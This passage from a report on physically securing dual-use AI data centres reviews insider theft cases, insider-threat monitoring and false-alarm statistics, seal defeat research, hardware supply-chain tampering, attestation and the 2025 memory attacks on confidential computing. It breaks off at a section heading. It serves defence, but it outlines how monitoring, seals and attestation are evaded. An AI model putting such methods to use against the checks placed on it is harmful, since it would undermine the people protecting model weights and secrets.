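Google had noticed earlier that month that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video at one in the morning in China, where Ding was, and he denied having another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. About three weeks later, an outsider told Google that Ding had pitched his company to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access within an hour and soon found hundreds of uploads in its logs. The FBI searched his house the day before he was due to fly back to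 China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He left the trade secret convictions in place. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

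On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

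It is hard to say how much damage Ding did. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he passed the secrets to anyone, and a defence expert doubted that anybody could rebuild Google's system from the documents. It is much clearer that Google's monitoring failed, because a "feeble" thief took what he wanted for a year. A competent thief would presumably have been harder to catch, since he would not have pitched to investors on a stage.

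### What the cases have in common

| Case | Way out | Time before discovery | Earlier warnings | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Unclassified network, then tapes | About six years | Monitoring alert in 1993; FBI suspicions from 1994 | Espionage inquiry into a different loss |
| Hard drives | Carried out of a vault | Up to 40 days | None known | Preparations for a wildfire |
| Quintana | Printed pages and a thumb drive | 82 days | None known | Police call at her home |
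| Snowden | Removable media | About a year | Disputed report of trouble in an earlier CIA job | Newspapers |
| Teixeira | Notes, printed pages and photographs | About a year | Supervisors saw him misuse his access | Leaked pages spreading online |
| Ding | Personal cloud account | 19 months | Alert about 66 files; badge in the wrong country | Tip from outside Google |

Most of these people had technical jobs that let them open far more files than any single task required. Lee and Ding wrote software, and Snowden and Teixeira kept systems running. Quintana's job was archiving, but it also gave her access to large numbers of documents. None of them had to break into a building. At a dual-use site, the administrators of shared storage and job-scheduling software have similarly broad access, and some may serve several tenants.

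In the Lee, Teixeira and Ding cases, somebody had a useful warning and did not pass it on or follow it up. The Los Alamos computer staff knew about large transfers but not about the FBI's suspicions, and the FBI did not ask for the logs. Teixeira's supervisors knew about the notes. Google had Ding's badge records and his laptop's location in separate systems. A person assigned to combine this information would have helped more than additional data.

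Routine monitoring did not lead to the discovery of any of the six losses, but the sample is biased because a theft that monitoring stops on the first day may never result in a trial or scandal. Private companies also have little reason to publicise failures. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that intrusions at data centres rarely become public because operators have no general duty to report them. The cases therefore show how monitoring can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

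The Ding and Lee cases also show the limits of prosecution. The government could prove that each man had copied the files, but it never proved that he did it for a foreign state. If a site relies on the threat of an espionage trial, the actual penalty may be a few months in prison, and a conviction does not recover the data.

### Executive Order 13587

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of government documents onto discs and gave them to WikiLeaks. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587. It requires every federal agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to appoint a senior official responsible for protecting them and to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. A national task force, led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, supports the agencies. Minimum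 standards for the programmes followed in 2012.

The order applies to agencies, and cleared contractors have similar duties under 32 CFR Part 117. In the campus example, the military building therefore needs a programme, but the AI company's building does not.

Snowden and Teixeira both stole secrets after the order took effect. The programmes were new when Snowden did so, but Teixeira's unit had had a decade to prepare. The unit failed mostly because people did not report what they saw, which an order alone cannot prevent.

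The first of a monitoring programme's three main parts is a record of what each user does. On classified networks, the monitoring software must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, keep copies of files that users move, and collect the contents of email and chats. It must also link each action to one person, so shared administrator accounts are a serious weakness. The logs should go immediately to a system that the monitored administrators cannot alter, because otherwise the people best able to steal could also delete the evidence.

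The software then compares this activity with fixed rules or with the user's normal behaviour. A rule might produce an alert whenever anyone copies a checkpoint to a new location. A behavioural model might produce one when an administrator who normally opens 50 files a day opens 5,000. Rules are easier to explain than behavioural models, but also easier to evade. Behavioural models can catch unfamiliar methods, but they may treat theft as normal if the thief increases his activity slowly and the model is trained on his first months of theft.

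### Controls on removable media

The second part of the programme limits how data can leave. Administrators can turn off USB ports in software, but another administrator can turn them on again, so a sensitive site may also physically block or remove the ports. If staff need to move files, the site can allow only registered, encrypted drives, and only at a few transfer stations. A trained transfer officer scans the files for malicious software, checks their classification and records who asked for them and why. The site can also apply the two-person rule to each transfer.

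Encryption protects a drive that someone loses, as happened in the 2000 case, but it doesn't stop a thief who is authorized to use the key. Bar codes reveal a missing object only when somebody takes inventory, and the inventory is reliable only if the records are accurate, as Los Alamos learned in 2004.

Bans on removable media are weakest where they allow exceptions. Administrators are the most likely to get an exception because they need to install updates and recover failed machines, and Snowden was an administrator. A site can reduce this risk by limiting each exception to one task and one day. It also has to treat printers and phones as removable media, because Quintana and Teixeira carried out paper documents. Random bag searches at the exit are crude, but they might have caught both of them.

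### Review by security, personnel and legal staff

The first person to read an alert usually can't tell what it means. Suppose the programme flags the military building's administrator because she copied 300 files at two in the morning. Security staff can see which files she copied and where they went. Her manager knows whether a storage system failed that night. Personnel staff know whether she has just resigned or had a bad review. Federal programmes therefore bring this information together in one small team instead of leaving each office to judge only the part it has.

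Lawyers decide what the team may look at and when it must hand the case over. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was exposed as a Russian spy, Congress passed a law requiring agencies to notify the FBI when they learn that espionage may have occurred. Lawyers also protect whistleblowers. Executive Order 13587 forbids insider-threat programmes from trying to detect or deter lawful disclosures, such as a complaint to an inspector general. Staff may not trust that protection if the monitoring software records their complaint.

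Sharing information about staff is harder on a campus with several employers. A cooling technician who works in all three buildings may seem unremarkable in each, even if her behaviour across the site would look worrying as a whole. The AI company might bar her from its hall and say nothing, for fear of a lawsuit. The landlord could require every tenant, in its lease, to tell site security when it withdraws someone's access, even if it keeps the reasons private.

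### Forty false alarms for two thieves

Because thieves are rare, even a well-run monitoring team faces the same difficulty that limits polygraph screening. Suppose a site has 4,000 staff, two of whom are stealing, and a detector that flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of honest people. These numbers are invented, but the detector is probably better than most real ones.

Suppose two of a site's 4,000 staff are thieves, and a detector flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of honest people. On average it flags 1.8 thieves and about 40 honest people, so only 4.3 per cent of those flagged are thieves, and a flagged person is very likely innocent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends heavily on how common thieves are.

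Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would help far more than catching every thief. The list would then have about four honest people and 1.8 thieves, so nearly one flagged person in three would be guilty. Catching every thief without cutting false alarms would hardly help, since the list would have two thieves and the same 40 honest people.

These figures are for a single round of checks, but most systems run continuously. A detector that ran weekly and made random errors would flag about 41 per cent of honest staff at least once a year. In practice the errors are not random, so it would repeatedly flag the same night-shift workers and administrators. Reviewers would learn to dismiss these alerts, even though the people flagged have the most opportunity to steal.

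The problem gets worse when software judges events one at a time. According to The Wire China, a Google system that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. If it wrongly flagged one event in 100,000, it would still produce 60 false alarms a day. Google's investigator may have closed Ding's case too quickly, but a team with a long queue will often have to decide based on one conversation.

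### What false alarms cost

Fully investigating all 42 people, at 40 hours each, would take one investigator about 42 working weeks. The team should therefore begin with checks that take minutes and don't require an interview or telling the person's manager, such as whether a repair order explains the copying. Only the few cases that remain justify reading someone's messages or questioning them, and the investigator should then check the person's answers against the logs. Google accepted Ding's signed statement even though its own records would have shown many more uploads.

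Monitoring also reveals a lot about honest people. Screen captures and keystrokes can include a medical appointment, a conversation with a union or a complaint about a supervisor. To protect privacy, a site can hide names during the first check, delete records of cleared cases after a fixed period, and log every search that investigators make. The log also protects secrets, because an insider threat team has some of the widest access on the site and a foreign intelligence service would like to recruit one of its members.

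False suspicion can do lasting harm. Lee had broken the law, but he spent nine months in solitary confinement while officials publicly linked him to an espionage case they could not prove. A former counter-intelligence chief at Los Alamos said that Lee's ethnicity had helped make him a suspect. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected this and pointed to Lee's suspicious conduct. Either way, ethnicity or national origin would be a bad input for a detector, because at an AI company it would flag hundreds of honest people.

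Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security*, reviewed the case of the missing hard drives at Los Alamos and also examined strain and morale among the laboratory's scientists. According to a summary by the American Institute of Physics, the review's findings included frequent, politically driven changes to the rules and a widespread lack of personal responsibility for security.

Low morale and fear weaken monitoring because they discourage people from reporting. Someone at Los Alamos may have hidden the drives to avoid admitting a mistake, and Teixeira's supervisors kept quiet partly because they expected an overreaction. Sites need to respond mildly at first to honest errors and minor concerns, or they will lose their best source of warnings. Colleagues often notice things that software cannot, such as an airman putting notes in his pocket.

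### Combining signals and removing the ability to copy

A second signal can shorten the list. Suppose the site adds another detector with the same accuracy and investigates only people flagged by both. If the detectors' errors are independent, the list will contain on average about 1.6 thieves and 0.4 honest people, so four in five people on it are guilty. However, the chance that at least one of the two thieves escapes detection rises from 19 to 34 per cent.

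It is optimistic to assume that the two detectors are independent, because someone with a sick child may log in at odd hours and download files to work at home, triggering both for the same innocent reason. If one in five of the 40 honest people flagged by the first detector also triggered the second, eight would remain, and only about 17 per cent of the people on the list would be guilty. That share is still four times what a single detector would give.

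The best combinations therefore use different kinds of evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested checking the weekly Los Alamos alerts against the names of people already under investigation, which would have reduced 180 names to very few. Comparing badge and laptop locations would have flagged Ding. But the intern testified that Google employees often swiped badges for one another after the company ordered them back to the office, so the same check would also have flagged many people who were staying at home but not stealing secrets.

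Where the job allows it, removing the ability to copy files works better than any of these measures. If only 20 of the 4,000 staff can export files, a detector with a 1 per cent error rate produces a false alarm among them in about one round of checks in five. The other staff have no legitimate reason to try to export files, so a blocked attempt is a much stronger warning sign than a large download was. It also becomes practical for the site to review every export by the 20 instead of relying on a statistical model.

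Researchers can do much of their work on files that never leave a central system, using terminals with no ports and no access to personal accounts. This is less convenient, and some will look for ways around the restrictions if approved transfers take days, so the operator has to make those transfers fast enough that people use them.

Protection also depends on what the thief wants. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold model weights, so that a thief could not send out terabytes even if the other defences failed. The limit would not stop the theft of small secrets such as Ding's screenshots or Teixeira's handwritten notes. To protect those, a site has to rely more on limiting who can read them.

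## Detecting tampering with hardware

Monitoring software records what people do on a computer, but it may not detect changes to the computer itself. A person with a few minutes at a rack could add a component, swap a drive or connect to a maintenance port without logging in. Sites therefore also need ways to detect tampering with the equipment.

### Seals, strong cases and equipment that erases itself

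Tamper-evident equipment is designed so that interfering with it leaves a trace an inspector can find. A numbered seal across the lid of a server is a simple example. The seal doesn't stop anyone from opening the lid, and it is useful only if somebody checks it afterwards.

Tamper-resistant equipment makes interference slow or difficult, for example by putting a chip in a steel case or hard resin. Tamper-responding equipment detects interference and reacts at once, usually by erasing its encryption keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions a more drastic version, an enclosure that destroys an AI chip if it detects tampering.

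An automatic response to tampering protects secrets even when no guard or inspector is nearby, but false alarms can be expensive. An operator can restore an erased key from a backup, but replacing a destroyed accelerator (a processor specialised for AI) may cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The main American standard for these protections is Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3, which NIST publishes and federal agencies must follow. It covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data. The chip maker AMD's guide to the standard, *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), summarises its four levels of physical security.

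| Level | Physical protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components | An encryption library running on a standard server |
| 2 | An opaque cover, and seals or coatings that show tampering | A network firewall with seals over its joints |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys if someone tampers with a cover or door; any seals have unique numbers | A hardware security module, which stores an organisation's most important keys |
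| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure, plus protection against deliberately induced faults | IBM's encryption cards for mainframes, which reached this level under the previous version of the standard |

Levels 3 and 4 also cover attacks that push a device outside its normal temperature or voltage range. At Level 3 the device must either react to such conditions or pass laboratory tests showing that they don't compromise it, while at Level 4 it must react.

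A FIPS rating applies to the module, not the server around it. AMD points out that whoever builds a chip into a product has to supply the coating and enclosure, so even a chip with good security features doesn't meet the higher levels by itself. A Level 3 module protects keys only while they stay inside it. Once a server has used a key to decrypt model weights, the weights are in the server's memory, and a technician can open the server with a screwdriver.

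### From the factory to the loading dock

Protection starts with choosing suppliers. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to find out where critical equipment and its firmware (the software built into a device) are designed, made, programmed, updated and serviced, and who ultimately owns each vendor. This applies to power and cooling equipment as well as computers. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend that AI developers buy from approved manufacturers, require suppliers to pass security terms on to their own suppliers, and use several sources where they can. This last step is hard for AI accelerators because few companies make the most powerful ones.

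Ownership records won't reveal a bribed engineer at a reputable factory, and a buyer has little power over a supplier's supplier. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The US government runs a Trusted Foundry programme of vetted chip manufacturers, but private companies can use it only for government contracts. In the campus example, the programme might supply some parts for the military building but none for the AI company's building.

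It is unclear how often spies tamper with hardware at the factory. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Tampering in transit is better documented. A 2010 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden described agency staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance implants and sending the equipment on to the customers.

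Sealing a shipment should make this kind of interception easier to detect. Shipments are most exposed in warehouses and when they change vehicles. According to NAVFAC, the Navy's engineering command, the US military requires one of four approved strap, cable or bolt seals on shipments of classified equipment and bans lead crimp seals. The recipient needs to get the seal's number separately from the shipment, because an attacker who can replace the seal can probably replace the delivery note too. Seals can't reveal changes made to a machine before it left the factory.

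On arrival, staff can compare serial numbers with the order, examine boards by eye and X-ray, and run electrical tests. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the chip's security features work, including that it rejects firmware without a valid signature. These comparisons need a reliable reference, because if someone altered the design before production, every board in the delivery will look the same.

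Random sampling is much better at catching widespread tampering than a targeted attack. In a delivery of 10,000 accelerators of which 100 have been altered, a random sample of 100 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If only five have been altered, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and the site would have to test about 4,500 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. These figures assume that the test always recognises an altered chip. An operator should therefore inspect every one of the few machines that hold keys or control other machines, and sample the rest.

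### The Los Alamos and Argonne seal tests

Seals are the cheapest protection in this chain, and a team of researchers spent years testing them, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory. Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, examined 94 kinds of seal, most of them in wide use in industry and government. They got past all 94 without leaving evidence that the normal inspection would detect. The 132 attacks each took one practised person between three seconds and about two hours, with an average of 4.3 minutes.

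By 2006 the team had studied 244 kinds of seal in detail and defeated all of them too. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the fastest attack on each seal took 1.4 minutes on average, and half took 43 seconds or less. The average is lower than in 1996 partly because it covers only the fastest attack on each seal. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, since each extra dollar in price added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack time. More than half of the 244 were used for critical purposes, and 19 per cent played a role in nuclear safeguards.

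The finding that every seal failed is based more on expert judgement than on tests of whether inspectors were fooled. The researchers confirmed only 7 per cent of their 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests on people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7 per cent in less formal tests. For about half, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34 per cent, the researchers had no users to test and judged the attacks' success themselves.

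A separate experiment supports the team's pessimism about inspectors. At a 2006 conference, 71 tamper-detection experts examined packages, some of which a college student had tampered with using simple methods. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports that the experts did no better than random guessing.

The team judged that 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often involved better installation and inspection than a redesigned seal. Another 27 per cent had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive. Inspectors should learn the weaknesses of the particular seal they check, study attacked samples, and practise spotting the likely signs of tampering. Sites must also protect unused seals and the records of seal numbers.

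Neither Johnston's article nor the Argonne presentation measures how much training improves detection. A site could measure it by slipping tampered seals into routine inspections and counting how many its inspectors find. The obstacle may be motivation, because *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that users almost never made the simple changes that would help.

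Johnston and Warner built more than 20 prototypes of "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until someone inspects it, so an intruder has time to hide the sign. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret when staff install it and erases the secret when anyone opens it, so an intruder can't hide the tampering without knowing the secret. They acknowledged problems with batteries, false alarms and extra work, and complained that nobody was interested in better seals.

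### Racks, repairs and the shredder

Room alarms can reveal that someone has entered a hall, but not which machine an authorised technician opened. To detect this, a site can fit each rack with a lock, a door sensor and a numbered seal. Staff legitimately break seals every day for repairs, so each repair order should record the old seal number, the new one and the people present. Staff can then treat a broken seal without a matching order as an incident.

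This system doesn't catch a technician who tampers with a machine during a genuine repair, because the seal and work order are both valid. A second engineer who understands the work is a better safeguard than an ordinary escort. The site can also photograph the inside of the machine before and after the repair, and require technicians to use parts from its own inspected stock. Staff may skip these precautions when they are under pressure to restart a training run. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly.

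Guo and Tomlinson also warn about chips that silently produce wrong results because of defects that manufacturing tests missed. A chip that gives wrong answers is therefore much more likely to be faulty than sabotaged, and staff will normally throw it away. If nobody examines any of these chips first, the site could destroy its only evidence of sabotage.

Software can't erase a failed drive that no longer responds, but a specialist may still be able to read it. If the site has encrypted the drive since it was first used, destroying the key makes the data unreadable. The government also requires classified drives to be physically destroyed, and NSA rules call for grinding solid-state drives into particles of about two millimetres.

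Failed accelerators retain less data because their main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but their boards also have permanent memory for firmware and settings. Manufacturers often want failed accelerators back under warranty, so a site that destroys them may have to pay for replacements.

A drive is easiest to steal after it leaves the rack and before it is shredded, when it may sit in a bin for days or a contractor may take it away. In 2022 Morgan Stanley paid a $35 million penalty after hiring a moving company with no experience of destroying data. The company sold thousands of the bank's devices, and some turned up on an auction site with customer data still on them. A site can avoid this by shredding drives on its premises the day they are removed, with two people checking each serial number at the rack and again at the shredder.

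### Measured boot and remote attestation

A visual inspection can't reveal altered firmware. Malicious firmware is also hard to remove, because it can survive both a new operating system and a new hard drive.

Measured boot creates a record of the software that a machine starts. A small, permanent piece of code runs first and loads the firmware, which loads the next program, and so on up to the operating system. Before each program hands over control, it calculates a hash of the next one. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of a program changes its hash completely. A security chip then updates its record according to this rule:

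new record = hash(old record joined to the next program's hash)

Each record depends on every earlier one and on their order, so a malicious program that starts late can't remove the trace of what started before it.

Remote attestation lets another computer check the record by sending the security chip a random number. The chip signs that number and the record with a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. If the signature is valid and the record matches an approved list, the checking computer can release the key that decrypts the model weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to check one another this way before they exchange training data, without relying on the servers that house them.

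Secure boot is a related protection that prevents software without an approved signature from starting. It is worth using alongside attestation, which gives someone outside the machine evidence of what software the machine is running.

Measured boot records how the machine started, so an attacker who exploits a software flaw an hour later may leave the record unchanged. Every firmware update also changes the expected record, so if the approved list is out of date, thousands of healthy machines may fail the check, and staff will be tempted to switch it off. An added device that changes none of the measured software won't appear in the record. The whole system also fails if someone extracts the private key from the chip, as researchers did in 2025.

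### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to use it. Confidential computing also encrypts data in the server's main memory and hides it from the operating system and the administrators. Intel's SGX does this for part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do it for a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others. Attestation then lets the customer verify that the protection is on. At a dual-use site, this could in principle let the AI company use the laboratory's machines without trusting its administrators.

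Three attacks in the autumn of 2025 showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can defeat this protection with cheap equipment. All three used a small device connected to the server's memory.

| Attack | Research teams | Cost of equipment | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 |
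| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; indirectly, Nvidia's confidential computing |

KU Leuven itself reported the cost of Battering RAM, while the cost of WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), a blog post by a maker of test equipment. TEE.fail matters most to new AI sites because it works on current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 among the affected platforms.

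TEE.fail also extracted the private keys used for attestation, sometimes from fully updated machines with trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with such a key can sign a false record. The researchers used stolen keys to run AI workloads without any protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation check. A customer would have received false proof that its model was protected.

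Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their threat model, meaning the attacks a product is designed to withstand. Intel said the same about TEE.fail. For Battering RAM, it also pointed to an extra memory encryption feature in some Xeon processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update can fix the weakness behind Battering RAM.

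The vendors' position is consistent with the threat models for confidential computing, which Keysight notes have always excluded physical attacks. It also makes sense for network attackers. But customers buy confidential computing largely to avoid trusting the company that runs the building, and Guo and Tomlinson describe it as protecting data even from data centre operators, whose employees can open the servers.

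TEE.fail works only if the attacker also controls the core of the operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). If a site never gives one person both administrator rights and access to the racks, an insider would have to find an accomplice or hack the server as well. Someone also has to open the machine, and normally switch it off, to fit the device. If a server restarts without explanation and its rack has been opened, staff should take it out of service and inspect it before it handles weights again.

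An attacker could buy their own server, extract its key at leisure and use the key to impersonate one of the site's protected machines. The checking computer should therefore accept signatures only from chips in the site's inventory, rather than from every genuine chip.

### What AI accelerators now protect

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale with confidential computing in 2023, encrypts data travelling between it and the server's main processor, prevents that processor from reading the accelerator's protected memory, and supports attestation. Google began offering H100s with these features for AI training and use in May 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption on the links between accelerators, which is important for frontier training because parts of the model constantly move over those links. In January 2026 Nvidia announced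 that its Rubin generation would extend the protection to an entire rack.

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that the Blackwell accelerator's memory isolation and code checks depend on the secure features of the server's main processor, so an attack on that processor can also undermine the accelerator. They also found that Blackwell's threat model excludes physical attacks. A research design called Ascend-CC has shown that an accelerator can stay secure even when the main processor is untrusted, but it is a prototype, far from a product that developers can buy in large numbers.

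The accelerator also must decrypt data to compute with it. Its memory is somewhat tamper-resistant because it sits in the same package as the processor, where it is harder to reach than the separate memory modules in the 2025 attacks. However, the package does not erase anything when someone opens it. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for both the processor cores and the memory. These features take years to develop, so developers have to ask for them before the manufacturer finishes designing the chip.

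Current accelerators therefore probably protect weights fairly well against an administrator who works remotely, but much less well against a skilled team with physical access to the hardware. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society seem to agree that the problem deserves attention. Their ranking of the most important work in AI security, reported in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), puts confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth.

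### The controller that can take over a server

Each server's baseboard management controller needs its own protection because it can undermine the server's security. Guo and Tomlinson explain that the controller can change startup settings, install firmware and control how the server boots, independently of the operating system. Security software on the server may not detect any of this.

Known weaknesses of these controllers include leaked passwords and insecure remote connections, so an attacker may never have to enter the building. In June 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a login bypass flaw in MegaRAC, a widely used brand of controller software, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

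A separate security chip should check the controller's firmware before it starts and restore a clean copy if the check fails. Attestation should cover the controller as well as the main processor, since otherwise a server could pass attestation while an attacker controlled it through compromised controller firmware. Besides isolating the management network, a site could apply the two-person rule to the controller's firmware updates. Staff also need to lock or disable the controller's physical ports, which a technician could otherwise use from the front of the rack.

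The controller can also help detect tampering. It records temperature, power use and fan speed, and on many servers it can report that someone has opened the case. Staff can compare those reports with repair orders. But an attacker who has taken over the controller can falsify its reports, so the sensors on the rack doors should report to a different system.

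## Separating military and civilian work on shared machines

Shared hardware can leak one tenant's secrets to another even if nobody has tampered with it. A dual-use site can separate military and civilian work in several ways. From strongest to weakest, it can give each group its own machines, switch one machine between two networks, have the groups take turns on a machine that is erased in between, or run both kinds of work at once in separate partitions. The stronger methods share less equipment but usually leave more of it idle.

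### The four zones of a supercomputer

A supercomputer is made up of many computers, called nodes, that work together over a fast network. *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides it into the four zones that NIST later adapted for AI data centres: access, management, computing and storage. Only the access zone, where users log in, connects directly to outside networks. The management zone contains the scheduler, the program that decides which job runs where.

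One user's data can reach another user in any zone of a shared machine. On a login node, users may be able to see one another's commands. The nodes that move large files in and out often bypass the ordinary firewall because it would slow them down. The scheduler acts on behalf of every user, so an attacker who takes it over gains very broad powers. Compute nodes can read one another's memory directly, which is fast but may bypass the operating system's protections.

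Storage is particularly hard to divide. Most file systems on shared machines rely on the nodes to enforce permissions, so an attacker who connects their own computer could control all the data. Encrypting data with a separate key for each user or group keeps them apart, which a single key for the whole file system doesn't do. Separate keys can also keep out administrators.

Guo and colleagues also warn that full administrator rights on one compute node may, depending on the settings, extend to every system in the supercomputer. Two tenants who appear to share only processors may therefore share much more.

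| Method | Example | What the two sides still share | Main cost in idle hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machines | El Capitan and Tuolumne | Site, staff, suppliers and system software | Neither side can use the other's spare capacity |
| One machine switched between networks | Red Storm | The above, plus the machine room and some processors | Duplicate storage and login nodes |
| Turns with erasure | Dark Storm | The above, plus nearly the whole machine | Everything stops during a changeover |
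| Partitions that run at once | CITADEL | The above, at the same time | Some duplicate storage and login nodes |

### Separate machines: El Capitan and Tuolumne

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses its largest supercomputer, El Capitan, for classified work on nuclear weapons. Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same architecture, is on the unclassified network. El Capitan can perform 2.79 quintillion calculations a second, according to the laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan*. The *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* lists a peak speed for Tuolumne that is about a tenth of that.

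If classified and open work run on separate machines, an intruder on the open machine has no network path to the classified one. But the two may still depend on the same power supply, technicians and manufacturer. El Capitan and Tuolumne also run the operating system that the three American nuclear weapons laboratories share. A malicious update could reach both machines, however well their networks are separated.

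The drawback of separate machines is that users of one cannot use spare capacity on the other. If classified work left a fifth of El Capitan idle for a week, open researchers could not use the idle part, even though it would be almost twice as powerful as Tuolumne.

Livermore opened El Capitan to unclassified work before using it for classified work. LeGendre and Bertsch (2025) report in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* that the laboratory accepted the machine in October 2024 and moved it to the classified environment in March 2025. During the open period, one team simulated a wind tunnel on 4,096 nodes, far more than Tuolumne, Livermore's smaller unclassified system, has. The manufacturer's staff could also install and test the machine before it held classified data.

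Los Alamos also moved a machine from open to classified work. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, and researchers spent its first year on open work in fields such as materials, disease and energy grids. The laboratory then moved it to a classified network and installed OpenAI's o3 model for national security research (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). A laboratory official quoted in *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) said this had always been the plan. Researchers doing open work lost the machine, although the laboratory planned another for basic science in 2026.

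Moving a machine permanently from open to classified work avoids the hardest problem in sharing, which is proving that no secrets remain when the open users return. But anything an intruder planted during the open period, such as malicious firmware, would move to the classified network with the machine. Such firmware might not be able to send secrets out, but it could still corrupt results. An operator should therefore reinstall and check both the firmware and the operating system before the move.

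### Red Storm's switchable cabinets

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico ran a supercomputer called Red Storm from 2005 to 2012 that could switch a large share of its processors between classified and open work. Tomkins and Camp (2003) give Sandia's reasons in *Architectural Requirements for the Red Storm Computing System*. Sandia's programmers wrote almost all their code on the unclassified side, but many of the calculations were classified. University partners also needed a large open machine. Tomkins and Camp considered switching the only practical way to meet all these needs.

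The original machine had 10,368 compute processors in three sections, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm* (2006). The two ends had 2,688 processors each, and one was normally classified and the other normally open. The 4,992 processors in the middle could join either end. "Disconnect cabinets" between the sections let operators physically disconnect the middle from one end and connect it to the other.

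The side using the middle section had 7,680 processors, about three-quarters of the machine. Two separate machines of that size would have needed 15,360 processors, so switching the section between sides reduced the total by about a third. Sandia could also give the whole machine to one side.

The processing cabinets contained no hard drives, so operators did not have to move disks when they switched. A Sandia press release, *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world’s most efficient in two of six categories*, describes the change as "the throw of a few switches". Each side had its own disks, login nodes and management workstations. Ballance, Noe and colleagues (2005) add in *Red Storm Infrastructure* that Sandia was providing each side with its own tape archive and its own cluster for displaying results.

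This duplicate equipment was the main drawback of the design. Each side's disks had to be fast enough for 7,680 processors, but the side without the middle section used them for only 2,688. Sandia also scheduled in advance what Jefferson and Sturtevant (2005), in *Red Storm Usage Model*, call "center section swings", so if classified users finished early, the middle section might sit idle until the next swing. Jobs in that section had to finish or save a checkpoint before each swing.

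The two sides still shared a room, electricity and cooling, and the same part of Sandia managed many of the systems on both. A mistake at the disconnect cabinets could have connected a classified network to an open one. The operator of a similar machine today should require two people to make the switch and a test of the separation before work restarts. The middle section's processors, memory and firmware also served both sides, so the operator would have to clear and check them each time the section switched sides.

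### Taking turns on the whole machine

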